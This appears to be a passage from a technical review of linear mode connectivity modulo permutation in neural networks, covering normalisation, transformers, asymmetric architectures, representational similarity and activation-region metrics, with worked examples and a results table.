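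Normalisation layers explain some of the failures. Averaging two matched units reduces the variance of their activity unless they are perfectly correlated. If each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.4, the average has variance 0.7, and such losses can compound from layer to layer. The statistics stored by batch normalisation then no longer match the network's activity, so Ainsworth and colleagues recommend recomputing them after averaging. They did not have this problem with layer normalisation. Group normalisation assigns units to groups by position, so permuting the units can change the function. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues correct the loss of variance by rescaling the inputs to the activation functions in the averaged network. Applying this correction after matching reduced the barrier by 74% for a ResNet on ImageNet and by 90% for one on CIFAR-10.

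Ainsworth and colleagues also list failures that normalisation does not explain, including narrow networks, networks early in training, and some networks trained with unsuitable learning rates. They constructed two small ReLU networks by hand that perfectly classify points by whether x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One checks x₂ in its first hidden layer and x₁ in its second, while the other does the reverse. Each hidden layer has two units, so there are only four permutations, and all of them leave a barrier. The conjecture concerns solutions that SGD finds, so this example does not refute it, but it shows that low barriers depend on training as well as on the architecture. The conjecture is almost impossible to refute for wide networks, because failing to find a suitable permutation does not prove that none exists.

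### More than two networks, and more than permutations

The conjecture requires one permutation per network that works for all pairs at once, but most of the evidence concerns networks compared two at a time. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that existing experiments support only the weaker, pairwise claim. It also offers some initial evidence for the stronger claim, showing that barriers among three networks fell as width increased.

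However, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* finds that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn from the outputs of another network, the barrier after permutation falls, rises and falls again as width increases (double descent).

In linear networks, a permutation can connect solutions that no continuous symmetry connects. Invertible changes of basis form two separate pieces, one with positive determinant and one with negative. Exchanging two units has determinant −1, so it moves a solution from one piece to the other. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this to prove that, in a family of linear networks with invertible weights, a path of perfect solutions connects any two perfect solutions once permutations are allowed. These paths can be curved, so the theorem does not prove the straight-line conjecture,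 even for these networks.

Barriers between transformers often remain even after researchers apply the best permutation they can find. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also use the continuous symmetries of attention and the residual stream. They permute the feed-forward units, rotate the residual stream, and match attention heads by the matrix products that determine what each head computes. One version of the method then adjusts the alignment to lower the task loss directly. They report the first low- and zero-barrier linear paths between separately trained vision transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 language models.

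This supports a broader form of the conjecture, in which permutations are only one of the symmetries to remove. But Theus and colleagues also obtained better results with "soft" permutations, which blend several units and generally change the function, so those improvements are not evidence that the original difference was a symmetry. Tran and colleagues found in 2026 that connectivity between transformers also depends strongly on how they encode token positions, so results for one design may not hold for another.

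### Networks built without the usual symmetries

Another approach is to remove symmetries from the architecture before training. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) did this in two ways in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. Their W-asymmetric networks fix some of each unit's incoming weights at random values, with a different set of weights fixed for each unit. Their σ-asymmetric networks use an activation function that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix. The networks being compared share the same fixed weights or matrix, so their units do not need to be matched first.

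The table gives the barrier in test loss at the midpoint. The last row is for a graph neural network, which processes data about connected items.

| Network and data | Standard | Standard, after matching | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.188 | About 0 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet, 8 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
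| Graph neural network, citation data | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

W-asymmetric networks had lower barriers than matched standard networks, but their separately trained weights were about as far apart as those of the standard networks. Symmetry therefore cannot be the only reason for this distance.

Along the straight line from initial to trained weights, the loss fell steadily in 26.3% of standard ResNets, 87.3% of σ-asymmetric ones and all 300 W-asymmetric ones. However, asymmetric networks sometimes took longer to train.

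Bayesian networks trained by variational inference improved only a little in most cases. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 57.1% for fully connected networks with eight layers and from 75.7% to 77.4% for a 110-layer ResNet, while a 20-layer ResNet stayed at about 82%. A 16-layer fully connected network improved much more, from 13.5%, barely above chance, to 55.2%. This gain seems more likely to come from fixing a training failure than from having fewer posterior modes, although the experiment cannot separate the two.

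A further experiment suggests that asymmetry is not the only relevant change. Lim and colleagues trained models to predict a ResNet's accuracy from its weights. The share of variance explained by one of these models, DeepSets, rose from 0.855 for standard ResNets to 0.936 for W-asymmetric ones. Removing permutation symmetry cannot explain that improvement, because DeepSets ignores the order of units by design.

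Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, retested W-asymmetric networks and found that the barriers depend heavily on the size of the constant weights. With large constants, fully connected networks again had low barriers without matching, and ResNets did to some degree. With constants of zero, the permutation symmetries were still absent, but the barriers were high, and matching the units reduced them about as well as in standard networks.

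Units can remain nearly interchangeable on the data even when they are not interchangeable on all inputs. For example, a unit with no connection to one pixel can often get the same information from neighbouring pixels. With large constants, a unit would need larger weights to take over another's role, so the same units tend to learn the same features in every run.

This works less well when the data vary in only a few directions, because many units then have similar constants in those directions. In a test with 64 hidden units, accuracy at the midpoint was 46.4 percentage points below the two trained networks' average when the data had two underlying dimensions, and 6.1 points below it when the data had 32.

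Large constants also make the network more nearly linear in its trainable weights. The constants largely determine which inputs activate each ReLU unit, so averaging two sets of weights for a layer almost averages the layer's outputs. Bürgin and colleagues prove a bound on the deviation from exact averaging. The bound becomes eight times smaller when the trainable part becomes four times smaller relative to the constant part. They also show that networks in this regime cannot approximate certain functions well. The low barriers in the 2024 experiments are therefore not the effect of removing symmetry alone.

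### A low barrier does not imply the same function

The linear model f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has no parameter symmetries. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and the correct output is x₁, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit perfectly, and so does every point on the line between them, so the loss barrier is zero. But on the new input (1, 0), the weights (1, 0) give an output of 1 and the weights (0, 1) give 0.

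Researchers often hope that trained networks will differ in function. In a talk on their conjecture, Entezari and colleagues said that networks must lie in one basin and be functionally diverse for their weights to be averaged. Ainsworth and colleagues merged two ResNets trained on different mixtures of image classes, and the merged network had a lower test loss than either original. This could not have happened if the originals had computed the same function and matching had made their weights identical.

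Two networks that compute the same function are also not guaranteed to have a low barrier between them after permutation. For example, each unit of a tanh network without biases can be written as (outgoing weight, incoming weight). A network with units (1, 1) and (1, 1) computes 2 tanh(x), and so does one with units (2, 1) and (0, −3). Averaging their weights gives units (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which compute only tanh(x). Exchanging units does not change this average, because the first network's units are identical. The difference comes from a redundant unit, which permutation matching does not remove.

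### Hidden representations have the same ambiguity

One can compare networks by the activity of their hidden units instead of their weights. A common method is to record the activity for a set of probe inputs and compute the inner product of the activity vectors for each pair of inputs. The resulting similarity matrix does not depend on the order of the units. Neuroscientists use such matrices to compare artificial networks with brains.

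Other symmetries can change this matrix greatly. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) with one hidden unit and the probe inputs are 1, 2 and −1. The unit's activity is 1, 2 and 0, so the inner product is 2 for the inputs 1 and 2, and zero for the other two pairs. Now add the unit 10 ReLU(1.5 − x) with outgoing weight zero, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The new unit's activity is 5, 0 and 25, which raises the inner product for 1 and −1 from 0 to 125 and makes these two inputs look by far the most similar.

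*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, published in September 2026, proves that a broad class of symmetries in networks with one hidden layer can change hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. Wider networks allow more such changes. For a ReLU network and a generic set of P probe inputs, with P at most one more than the number of network inputs, these changes can bring the correlation with any reference matrix arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. The network needs at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum width for this, which is 44 for ten probe inputs. Networks that compute different functions can also have very similar matrices.

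Choosing the parameter with the smallest sum of squared weights can remove the ambiguity. Under certain conditions on the features, all parameters of a ReLU network that minimize this sum give the same matrix at any sufficient width. Minimizing the sum eliminates idle units and weights each remaining feature by its contribution to the function. Training with weight decay may not reach this minimum. The theorems show which representations are possible, but not how much those of trained networks vary. They are therefore a reason to check for idle and rescaled units before interpreting a similarity score.

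### Comparing activation regions

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) proposes a measure for ReLU layers that is unaffected by permutation and positive rescaling. After fixing the scale of each unit, the method records which sample inputs activate it. The distance between two units is the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of inputs activating at least one of them that activate only one. On the inputs 0 to 5, ReLU(x − 1) is active at four points and ReLU(x − 2) at three of the same four, so their distance is ¼. MinHash compresses the activation records to make the comparison practical for large samples, and an assignment algorithm pairs the units of the two layers.

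Comparing hidden layers by their activation regions avoids the instability of sorting units by their weights, but activation regions do not determine the function. They do not depend on the outgoing weights, so the distance between the hidden layers of ReLU(x) and −ReLU(x) is zero.

The measure can also separate networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) equals its reversed form, ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1) − 2, but their best-matched units are at distance ½ on the integers from −3 to 3. Kutomanov's measure compares how two layers divide up the inputs, so showing that two networks compute the same function still requires comparing their outputs.
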